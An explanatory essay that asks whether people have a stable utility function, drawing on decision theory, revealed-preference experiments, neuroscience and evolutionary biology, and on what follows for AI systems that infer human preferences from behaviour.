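# Do People Have a Utility Function? Context-Dependent Accounts of Human Values and What a Preference Learner Could Recover

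## What it means to say that a person has a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Economists base much of their theory of choice on it, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use a close relative, the reward function, when designing machines that work out what people want. Much of this work assumes that each person has one such function, that it stays the same across situations, and that the person acts on it with some error. A number of psychologists, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers doubt this. They describe human values as a collection of drives, habits, rules and competing motives, each brought out by particular situations.

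The meaning of "utility" has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance at 20,000 while a pauper could not, because each extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill later used the word for pleasure or happiness. When most decision theorists now say that tea has more utility than coffee for someone, they mean only that she prefers tea. Her preferences need not be selfish. For example, she may rank a gift to charity above a lavish dinner.

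### From preferences to numbers

A person's utility function is built from a preference ordering, which ranks options by comparing them two at a time. A proper ranking must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that the person can compare any two options. Offered tea or coffee, they either prefer one or like them equally. Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa also prefers tea to cocoa. The best-known defence of transitivity is that a trader could drain money from anyone who violates it. Completeness seems plausible for drinks but much less so for large matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, and it is hard to insist that everyone must either prefer one or like them equally.

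If a ranking of finitely many options meets both conditions, we can assign the options numbers that follow it. These numbers show only the order, but when outcomes are uncertain, the distances between the numbers matter too. Suppose a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. She gives 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 5 to carrying one and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the numbers were 8, 4 and 2, the order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would be worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it.

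In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an earlier idea of Frank Ramsey's, found a way to measure how far apart options are on a person's scale of preference. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

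The method works only if her preferences over lotteries meet two further conditions. Continuity means that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one. People accept something like this whenever they take a tiny risk of being killed by crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence means that a shared part of two gambles should not affect the choice between them. For example, someone who prefers cake to pie should also prefer "cake if heads, nothing if tails" to "pie if heads, nothing if tails". Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if she can be represented as maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as with temperature scales.

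Real people's choices most famously violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the early 1950s. In one version there are a hundred tickets, and a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many choose the second. No utility function allows both choices, because the first implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies the reverse. Philosophers still argue over whether the choices are irrational, but anyone who makes both is not maximising expected utility over amounts of money.

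### Reward and learned value

A utility function scores outcomes. For decisions that unfold in steps, AI researchers and economists use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The reward is the immediate score, while the value of a state is the total discounted reward that follows from it if the person acts well. An action with a low reward can therefore lead to a state with a high value, and an action with a high reward can lead to a state with a low one.

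A person on a couch on a rainy evening can stay there, for a reward of 1 per period, or walk to a café. Walking in the rain has a reward of −2, and sitting in the café then gives a reward of 3 per period forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, being in the café has a value of 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30, so walking there has a value of −2 + 0.9 × 30 = 25. Staying on the couch forever has a value of 10, so walking has the higher value despite its lower immediate reward.

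She has to learn all of this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value. After each try, the agent moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it got plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If all her estimates begin at 0 and she moves them halfway each time, one wet walk lowers her estimate for "walk to the café" to −1, although its true value is still 25. If she then stays at home, her behaviour reflects a poor estimate, not a change in her reward function. A person's actions follow learned value more directly than reward.

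### How machines infer what people want

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked how to do the inverse, recovering the reward from the behaviour, so that nobody has to write down what counts as a good route home or a clean table. Rawat and Rust describe what may be the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of its routes by 16–24%. The method needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, originally that people behave optimally. Even under that assumption, many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

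The Boltzmann rule relaxes the demand for perfect choice. It sets the probability of a choice c as P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is the choice's utility, or its expected utility if the outcome is uncertain, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best. If one of two snacks is better by one unit, she takes it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that researchers have applied the rule not just to actions but also to people's ratings of two options side by side and even to what they say. They also object that it covers only random error, when people's errors are often systematic. Economists reach nearly the same formula by assuming that the person chooses optimally but sees something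 the researcher does not, so her choices only look random from outside.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines an assistance game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that the human knows and the robot has to infer. The robot should learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning without coming to want coffee itself. In the paper's example, θ is the weight on paperclips and 1 − θ is the weight on staples. The human can make two items, and the robot can make ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, but a robot that saw this might well make ninety more, for a joint reward of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each and the robot responds by making fifty of each, the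 reward is 51. So a person who knows that a robot is watching has a reason to act differently from one who is alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that plain expert demonstration is in general not the best way to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the human knows the true goal and the robot must infer it.

All of these methods assume that a person's reward function stays the same. Inverse reinforcement learning pools what someone did on Monday with what she did on Thursday, which makes sense only if she was pursuing the same reward on both days. The Boltzmann rule treats variation as noise around fixed utilities, so if the utilities changed, a learner would wrongly treat the change as noise. In an assistance game, θ is drawn at random before play begins and never changes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences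 of a Learning Agent*, relax this by letting the person start out ignorant of her reward, like a film viewer who tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers, but the true reward is still fixed.

### Three claims that often run together

"People have utility functions" can mean at least three things. The behavioural claim is that people choose as if they were maximising a utility function. The neural claim is that the brain computes one. The reflective claim is that the values a person would hold after careful thought amount to a utility function, however she acts in the meantime.

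The behavioural claim is the easiest to test. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, economists say she has revealed a preference for the first. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function fits a record of purchases exactly when no basket is revealed preferred, directly or through a chain of comparisons, to one that was bought when the first cost strictly less (Echenique 2019, *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*). A shopper can pass this test by following a rule of thumb, without maximising anything. If she always spends half her money on bread and half on fruit, she will pass at any prices, because she buys exactly what someone maximising the product of the two quantities would buy.

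Her case also shows why the neural claim needs its own evidence. Many neurons fire more or less strongly as the subjective value of an option rises or falls, and neuroeconomists have often concluded that some part of the brain exists to represent value. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, dispute this for the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and for every other region. The correlation is weak evidence because a neuron that tracks attention or effort will often track value too. Philosophers similarly object that the theorems don't show that a person has a utility function, only that one can represent her preferences. Lyle Zynda and others point out that if a model with a utility function fits her preferences, so does another model in which she fails to maximise expected utility and has odd degrees of belief.

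The reflective claim can be true even of people who often choose inconsistently. Economists often treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach implicitly assumes that each person has an inner rational agent whose choices are distorted by faulty psychology. Their objection has force, because showing that someone made an error does not show that she has a stable, context-free ranking, though some people may still have one.

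Evidence against one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence against the others. Someone who makes Allais's choices may decide on reflection that one of them was a mistake, and her considered values can still fit a single utility function. The bread-and-fruit shopper still passes Afriat's test even if Hayden and Niv are right about the brain. Conversely, a brain could compute an exact value for every snack on the table but compute different values each hour, so that no single ranking fits what the person eats.

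### Mara, the fruit and the doughnut

Suppose Mara often has to choose between a piece of fruit and a doughnut. She picks the fruit 75% of the time when she is full and 25% of the time when she is hungry. The accounts differ on what, if anything, she prefers.

Real people shift in the same direction, though by much less. March and Gluth (2025), in *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, had 70 people choose between pairs of foods labelled for nutritional quality, once hungry and once after a protein shake. The odds of choosing the tastier food were about a fifth lower after the shake, whereas Mara's odds of choosing fruit change ninefold. Hungry participants also looked more at the pictures of the food and less at the labels. In a follow-up with 70 participants, March, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*,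 added choices between a small book coupon soon and a larger one later, and between money for oneself and money for a charity. Hunger again made people choose tastier food, but it did not make them more impatient or more selfish. This counts against the idea that hunger changes all of a person's preferences.

A defender of a single utility function can reply that Mara's options have been badly described. A swimsuit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis court, even if the traveller's values haven't changed. Similarly, "a doughnut while hungry" and "a doughnut while full" may be different outcomes, with one stable function covering both. This is reasonable, since hunger plausibly changes what a doughnut does for her. But if she also switched whenever the plate was blue, treating "a doughnut on a blue plate" as a different outcome would preserve the single function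 just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry gives the general worry that, with enough freedom to redescribe the options, any behaviour comes out as rational, and the theory no longer sets a standard that anyone could fail. Some limit on the descriptions has to come from outside the theory, perhaps from simplicity or from a view about what a person can reasonably care about.

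Those who reject the single function answer the question about Mara differently. Evolutionary theorists point to hunger, one of many drives that natural selection favoured because they once led to more surviving children, though Mara isn't thinking about children when she reaches for the doughnut. In shard theory, a proposal from AI alignment researchers, past rewards have built up one set of influences that becomes active when she is hungry and another when she is full. Researchers who study ecological rationality think she uses simple rules that ignore most of the available information and do well in the surroundings they fit. Laboratory psychologists separate her habits, which a situation sets off whether or not she still wants the result, from the choices she makes to get something she wants now. Some decision theorists suspect that she has no ranking of fruit against doughnut, or that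 she is better modelled as several agents who each influence her choice. Moral psychologists and contractualist philosophers look to rules and agreements. On their account, she might leave the last doughnut because she has asked herself what would happen if everyone felt free to take it. In active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, her preferences are a kind of expectation, and she eats to bring about the bodily states she predicts for herself.

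## The case that one utility function underlies human choice

Defenders of a single utility function argue that a person's choices are consistent enough for one scale to summarise them, and that critics often mistake a change in someone's circumstances for a change in their values. Their evidence comes from budget experiments, brain imaging and the way people justify one value by appealing to another.

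### Testing a record of choices

Suppose a shopper has $12 a week for bread and fruit. In week one a loaf costs $1 and a bag of fruit costs $2, and she buys 2 loaves and 5 bags. In week two the prices swap, and she buys 5 loaves and 2 bags. At week-one prices the second basket would have cost 5 + 4 = $9, so she turned it down even though she could afford it with $3 to spare. At week-two prices the first basket would also have cost $9, and she turned that down too. If more food is better than less, no utility function fits both choices, because each basket would have to rank above the other. The condition in Afriat's theorem, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), rules out loops like this one.

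Suppose instead that she had bought 6 loaves and 3 bags in week one, and 3 loaves and 6 bags in week two. Each basket would have cost $15 in the other week, so she never chose one when she could have afforded the other, and her record passes the test. The utility function that Afriat's theorem guarantees is also continuous, rises with every extra item, and never favours extremes over mixtures. For this shopper, with b loaves and f bags, one such function is the smaller of b + 2f and 2b + f. Both her baskets score 12, and nothing else she could afford scored higher.

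The product b × f fits her purchases equally well, but the two functions give different rankings of baskets she has never faced. The earlier function ranks 12 loaves and 1 bag above 4 of each (14 against 12), while the product ranks them the other way round (12 against 16). Because more than one function can fit the same choices, Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, recovers a set of utility functions instead of one when he uses Afriat's theorem to infer the objective of an opponent's radar.

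Real records nearly always contain loops, so economists measure how serious they are. The usual score, the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest fraction of every budget a researcher can keep while removing all the loops. A record with no loops scores 1. The inconsistent shopper scores 9/12 = 0.75, since her loop disappears once her budgets shrink to $9. As a benchmark, *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, and they averaged 0.60.

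*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known large test. Its participants were 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round. Consistency scores averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's inconsistencies. Scores were 5.1 percentage points lower for older people than for younger ones, 3.3 points lower for people on low incomes than for those on high incomes, 2.6 points lower for the less educated than for the more educated, and 2.4 points lower for women than for men.

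Choi and colleagues also found that households had 15–19% more wealth when the person managing their money scored one standard deviation higher on consistency, after controlling for income, education and occupation. They take this as a sign that consistency reflects a general ability to make good decisions. If they are right, consistency with a utility function matters outside the laboratory.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, set a harder test, with three accounts and 50 rounds. Only 16.1% of their subjects were perfectly consistent, but 63.1% scored above 0.95. For 85.1% of subjects, violations of independence, the condition that Allais's choices break, mattered less than violations of two more basic requirements, which are to rank options consistently and never to choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another on offer. Just 28.0% of subjects scored above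 0.95 once Dembo and colleagues imposed both basic requirements. Expected utility therefore does not do much worse than rival theories that drop independence, but that is because people break the rules that all these theories share. In a companion paper, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), they found that people are about as consistent when they don't know the odds as when they do.

People's choices are rarely perfectly consistent, but they are usually far from random. None of the subjects in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* satisfied GARP exactly, but the median subject committed 59 violations, compared with about 4,570 for simulated random choosers. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* applies the same test outside money and food, to people's sense of which solution to a moral dilemma feels most right.

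### What a high score leaves open

A person can score well for consistency by following a rule that ignores most of what is at stake. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people almost always put everything in the same account. Someone who always does this gets a perfect score, since she maximises the function "points in account one", even though the other account would often have given her more points. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so a person who cares only about money should treat them alike. When Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of every choice to the record, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

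A high consistency score also doesn't reveal how someone chose. Roundworms pass the test in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, which sensibly concludes that passing doesn't establish reasoning. People may choose more like the worms than economists have assumed. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Yoram Halevy and Guy Mayraz in which most subjects preferred to invest by simple rules they set themselves. This doesn't refute the claim that people choose as if maximizing a utility function, but the more easily a crude rule passes the test, the less a pass reveals about what a person cares about. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which proposes scores of this kind for evaluating and training large language models, also notes that coherence doesn't restrict which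 objective the behaviour serves.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether consistency carries over from one setting to another. In their experiment, 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China completed a 22-round version of the two-account task. The researchers also scored the consistency of the same people's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months. The average scores were almost equal, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the shops, but individuals' two scores were not correlated. In a separate group of 302 shoppers, consistency scores on three laboratory tasks, about risk, sharing and food, correlated with one another, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.41.

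This makes it harder to read the Dutch results as evidence of one general ability. However, the supermarket scores are noisy, and noise alone pulls a correlation towards zero. Chen and colleagues compared each person's choices with random reshufflings of those choices. They could confidently distinguish 77% of participants from random choosers in the experiment, but only 23% in the supermarket.

The most important limit is that the test covers only a short time. Someone who completes 25 rounds in one sitting is about as hungry, tired and cheerful in the last round as in the first. Her score shows that one function fits her choices in that state, but it doesn't show that the same function will fit them next week. *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger on Choice Behavior* reports that hunger had no significant effect on how consistently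 people divided tokens between two lotteries. That is reassuring about their competence, but someone can be equally consistent on two occasions while wanting different things. Mara could score 1 both before and after lunch even if her preference between fruit and doughnuts reversed.

### One scale in the brain

To choose between chocolate and salad, a person has to weigh taste against health. Some neuroscientists think the brain does this by converting both into a single quantity, a common currency. That would explain why choices are as orderly as they are.

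Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, review the imaging studies behind this view. In a typical study, people in a scanner choose between items or rate them. Researchers use the answers to assign each item a value, then look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with that value. Studies that compared food, consumer goods, money and gains in reputation in the same people found overlapping activity in the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex (the lower front part of the brain near the midline), the striatum deep inside the brain, and the insula. Researchers could predict from activity in this network which of two items a person would choose, at least when the person valued one much more than the other. The striatum responded both when people received money and when they gave it to charity.

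Hayden and Niv's objection, that a signal for attention or effort will often track value too, applies to much of this evidence. Researchers also infer the values from the person's own choices, so a region that matches them could be responding to anything that goes along with choosing an item. The overlap is also incomplete. Brosch, Sander and their colleagues asked people how much they liked activities such as eating an apple, and how important they found behaviour such as correcting injustice. The first question activated the usual value network, but the second produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the dorsal striatum. When they wrote their review, this was the only imaging study to have found this pattern, and they called for replication.

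In *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain*, Fransen (2026) scanned people while they valued items with several attributes and their goals shifted. Visual areas represented the attributes in the same way regardless of the goal. Parts of the prefrontal cortex converted the attributes into values that depended on the goal, and activity along its upper midline combined those into one overall value. On this evidence, the brain may well compare options in a common currency at each moment, but an option's value in that currency depends on what the person is trying to do.

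### Values that explain other values

A stranger can predict that a woman doesn't want a scorpion in her bedroom, even if she has never found one there and nothing in her past behaviour shows the preference. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, takes such predictions as evidence that human values have an underlying order. People want many things only as means to other things, so someone who knows a few of a person's basic values, and what that person believes about the world, can work out the person's other values. The stranger can predict the woman's preference because scorpions threaten health and nearly everyone values health.

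His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. She doesn't want the vaccine for its own sake but because she wants to avoid the flu and believes that it will help. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is how much she values o for itself, and each Impact term is the difference that o makes, by her own beliefs, to her prospects for some further outcome xᵢ. To calculate one, take the expected value of the further outcome if o happens and subtract its expected value if o does not happen.

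Suppose that Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss is 4 with the vaccine and 10 without it, so the impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she counts a sore arm as −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her. If she believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and the vaccine would be worth −1, so she would skip it even though her basic values had not changed.

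This is perhaps the most attractive version of the single-function view, because it explains why everyday preferences change so much. A doughnut relieves hunger only when Mara is hungry, so her liking for doughnuts could rise and fall while r stayed fixed. The order among values also helps a learner. If it sees Miriam get vaccinated, it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then that she would probably want other protection against it.

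De Font-Reaulx doesn't think a bare utility function is enough, though. It can assign numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't record that Miriam wants the first because of the second. A machine that used inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no grounds for predicting that she wants to avoid the flu, and it might keep offering her vaccines after they had stopped being useful. He recommends representing a person's values as a network that includes their beliefs about what leads to what.

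The learner therefore has to recover beliefs as well as values. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, he may like anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he wrongly believes that smoking is nearly harmless.

The argument is weakest at the bottom of the network, where chains of means and ends stop at things a person wants for their own sake. The formula takes the value of these things, r, as given. It doesn't require r to be the same on Monday and Thursday, or rule out several r's that apply at different times. De Font-Reaulx relies on the neuroscience of value for the claim that everything reduces to one basic currency, so this part of his case is only as strong as that evidence.

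### Counting the context as part of the outcome

George Stigler and Gary Becker took the single-function view furthest in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as fixed and explain changes in behaviour by changes in circumstances. On their account, someone who grows to love music over the years has the same tastes as before. Practice has made her better at listening, so an hour of music now gives her more of what she always wanted. Treating a doughnut as a different outcome for Mara when she is hungry follows the same approach.

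Choi and colleagues write utility as U(x₁, x₂; ω), where ω is something other than the amounts in the two accounts, such as the time or the payoff level a person has come to expect. Her choices will pass GARP if ω stays fixed, but they may fail if ω varies and the researcher ignores it, even though she follows one function throughout.

Economists routinely relabel goods like this. As Echenique explains, they extend the theory of the consumer to risk and to time by treating money in one state of the world, or in one year, as a different good from money in another. The extended theories are still testable because each limits how a person can value these goods relative to one another. Expected utility theory, for example, applies the same function of money to every state and weights it by the state's probability. So a risk-averse person who buys more income for rainy days than for sunny ones,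 without thinking rain likelier or finding rainy-day income cheaper, isn't maximising expected utility.

Without such a tie, relabelling makes the test worthless. If we count week-one and week-two bread as different goods, and do the same for fruit, the shopper who scored 0.75 now passes. She could not have bought week-two goods in week one, so she never turned down one basket for the other. She would have passed whatever she bought, and her record no longer helps predict what she will buy in week three.

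Chen and colleagues tested whether a context should be treated separately. They scored how well one utility function fit each shopper's purchases in each of two seasons, then in both seasons combined, and checked whether the combined score was lower than both separate scores. Because longer records contain more chances for inconsistency, they compared this drop with the average drop when they split the same purchases at random. Spring differed from autumn, with a drop of 0.012 against 0.009 for random splits. Mealtime purchases differed from those at other hours (0.035 against 0.030), and discounted purchases from full-price ones (0.033 against 0.030). The differences between 2019 and 2020, and between workdays and days off, could have been due to chance.

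Some contexts therefore do change what people buy, as the critics say, but ignoring them cost at most about half a percent of the budget beyond what chance would produce. That favours the defender, though supermarket choices are noisy enough to hide larger shifts. It is also hard to tell whether such a shift reflects a change in people's circumstances or in what they want. Shoppers leaned more towards vegetables in spring, and Chen and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which fit the purchases. Vegetables are freshest then, which would be a change in circumstances of the sort Stigler and Becker had in mind. But spring also follows the Chinese New Year, when people resolve to eat better, and that looks more like a change in what they want.

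Including the right context makes a large practical difference to a preference learner. Suppose Mara is hungry half the time. Over a month she picks fruit and doughnuts equally often, so a learner that applies the Boltzmann rule without hunger as an input will infer that she is indifferent. It will predict a 50% chance of fruit on every occasion, when the true chance is 75% if she is full and 25% if she is hungry. With β = 1, a learner that includes hunger will infer that the utility of fruit is about 1.1 units higher than that of doughnuts when she is full and 1.1 units lower when she is hungry. A later section covers learners whose reward weights shift with context in this way.

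The hunger label is worth including if it also predicts choices the learner has not yet seen. If Mara wants the doughnut because it is filling, then eating a sandwich beforehand should make her more likely to choose the fruit, and hunger should also affect her choice between a stew and a salad. A label for blue plates would give no reason to expect her to choose one meal over the other.

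## Evolved drives: why people do not aim at reproductive fitness

People do not aim at reproductive fitness, although it is an obvious candidate for the function underlying everyone's choices, if there is one. Natural selection favours inherited traits that leave more copies of themselves, whether through an individual's own offspring or those of relatives. Biologists call success on this measure inclusive fitness. One might expect people to want it because every living person descends from people who did well on it.

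The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued that people don't aim at reproductive fitness, and that organisms execute adaptations instead of maximising fitness. An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that spread because it solved a recurring problem for ancestors, such as finding food. Selection shaped these mechanisms over many generations, but it can't adjust a particular person's behaviour as it happens. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, conclude that behaviour is adaptive today, other than by luck, only where present conditions resemble past ones in the respects that matter to the mechanism. A mechanism may have a goal, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but they think "have as many descendants as possible" probably couldn't work as one, because nobody learns early enough how a choice, such as what to eat, affects their number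 of great-grandchildren.

Caribou show what happens when conditions change. They time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that a warming climate has put plant growth out of sync with day length, but caribou still migrate by day length.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, popularised the distinction with the example of taste. Sugar and fat were once scarce and valuable, so people who liked them had more surviving children. Both are now cheap and often harmful, but people like them as much as ever. Yudkowsky remarks that nobody deliberately trying to maximise their fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. *Adaptation executors* argues that if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too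 few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

Artificial sweeteners set off the receptors for sweetness while supplying almost no energy, and people buy them for that reason. Contraception similarly lets people satisfy sexual desire without conceiving. Someone maximising fitness might use it to space out births, but not to stay childless while able to raise children. Attachment can also form without its original reproductive benefit, since people who adopt a baby usually come to love it although they share no recent ancestry with it.

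Sperm donation is perhaps the clearest case of people not aiming at reproductive fitness. A donor can father many children without paying to raise any of them, so if men wanted descendants as an end in itself, they would compete to donate and pay to do so. Instead, clinics advertise for donors and often pay them. Our ancestors could not donate sperm, so selection could not have favoured a desire to do it. It favoured desires for sex and for the company of one's own children, which give a man little reason to donate.

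### What an observer would get wrong

Suppose a preference learner assumes that people act optimally to maximize some quantity, and it observes a band of hunter-gatherers picking ripe fruit, looking for partners and defending their children. Reproductive fitness alone explains all of this behavior, so the learner might infer that people aim at it. In a modern city, it would then wrongly predict that men are eager to donate to sperm banks, and if it tried to help people get what it thought they wanted, it might keep them from using contraception.

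A preference learner that rules out fitness as a person's goal can still confuse a cue with what the person wants. Suppose a learner models what Mara eats and drinks using three possible rewards: fitness, energy and sweetness. It gives them equal prior probability and uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Its first data are her choices between ripe and unripe fruit. All three rewards are one unit higher for the ripe fruit, so each implies a 73% chance that she picks it. These choices can't distinguish the three rewards, however many the learner observes.

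Then she chooses between diet cola and water. The sweetness reward favours the cola by one unit, so it again predicts a 73% chance that she takes it. The cola contains almost no energy and does nothing for her fitness, so the other two rewards predict 50%. If she takes the cola ten times in a row, sweetness becomes (0.73 ÷ 0.5)¹⁰, or about 45, times more likely than either of the others, and the learner will give it a probability of 96%.

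The learner might now mistakenly add sweetener to Mara's soup, because the true explanation wasn't on its list. Perhaps she likes something sweet with lunch and chooses diet cola because she is watching her weight. Offering her a choice between diet cola and an ordinary cola that tastes the same would help to test this. If only sweetness mattered, she would be equally likely to take either, and the chance of her choosing the diet cola at least nine times out of ten would be only about 1%.

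More data on drinks would not be enough if a preference learner considered only biological functions and sensory cues as candidates for what people value. Yudkowsky describes a taste bud as a sensor connected to circuitry that makes a person want more food like what they have just eaten. People can also have preferences about that circuitry. Yudkowsky likes chocolate, wishes it were less harmful, and would accept a change to either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. Neither "maximise sweetness" nor "maximise fitness" captures these preferences.

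### People who act as if they were maximising fitness

Human behavioural ecologists, who study how people's behaviour affects their survival and reproduction, are more impressed by how adaptive that behaviour is. *How evolutionary behavioural sciences can help us understand behaviour in a pandemic* (2020) describes their usual assumption that people's preferences respond to cues in the environment and so guide them towards broadly adaptive behaviour. This doesn't require anyone to think about fitness. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026), it is an extremely useful approximation to say that selection makes organisms look designed to maximise their inclusive fitness.

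Lifelong celibacy looks like a hard case for this view, but it can spread a man's genes if it leads his relatives to have enough extra children. A man shares half his genes by descent with his own child and a quarter with a full brother's child. If he becomes a monk and gives up two children, more copies of his genes are passed on only if his brothers have more than four extra children as a result. His parents share a quarter of their genes with every grandchild, so they need only more than two extra, and three would be enough for them but not for him.

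Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, studied Buddhist farmers and herders in western China, where parents sometimes sent a son to the monastery. Men with a monk brother had more children. Men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as men without one, in the wording of a 2023 correction.

Von Pein and colleagues (2023) argue in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits* that the figure for grandchildren reflects who was in the comparison group. First-born sons rarely became monks, so a man with only one son was very unlikely to have a monk in the family. Families were also limited to three children, so men with one son probably had more daughters than other men. Women in the sample had about half as many children as men, so men with more daughters would have fewer grandchildren even if having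 a monk in the family had no effect. Micheletti and colleagues (2023) reply in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* that people sometimes misunderstand the aims of such work, and that they were testing whether their model's conditions held in this population. That is a reasonable aim, but a 15% gap is small enough for a badly chosen comparison group to matter.

Other evidence also supports this. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* (2025) followed older Tibetans from the same region for seven years and found that those with a monk in the household were less likely to die, after adjusting for demographic differences. However, households that can spare a son may be better off in ways the adjustment missed. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (2026) tested the idea across societies, including the prediction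 that more celibates will come from the sex whose marriages cost more.

Even if the behavioural ecologists are right about monks, the parents need not have been aiming for more grandchildren. They could have worried about dividing the herd between too many sons, or admired the monastery. Fitness can therefore be a good guide to what people do where the old cues still track it, and a learner could sensibly use it to guess which drives people have, but it would be a poor thing to maximise on their behalf. It is also least reliable as a guide in new conditions, such as the arrival of an unfamiliar disease, because selection is slow and people can copy harmful customs from one another.

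### How much the genes specify

Tooby and Cosmides expected selection to have built many specialised mechanisms, including ones for choosing mates and helping kin. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that many human values can't have arisen that way. He starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system to value trees. The system will probably learn a concept of "tree", but nobody can say before training which parts of the network will encode it, so the engineers can't wire a reward to it in advance.

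Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. Children learn what death is, and different brains store the idea in different cells. Genes therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and produces fear. The same is true of thoughts about family, status, or money already wasted on a failing project. Genes can specify reactions to sensory signals, because sensory cells such as those in the eye develop in predictable places, so a circuit that responds to cute faces would be possible.

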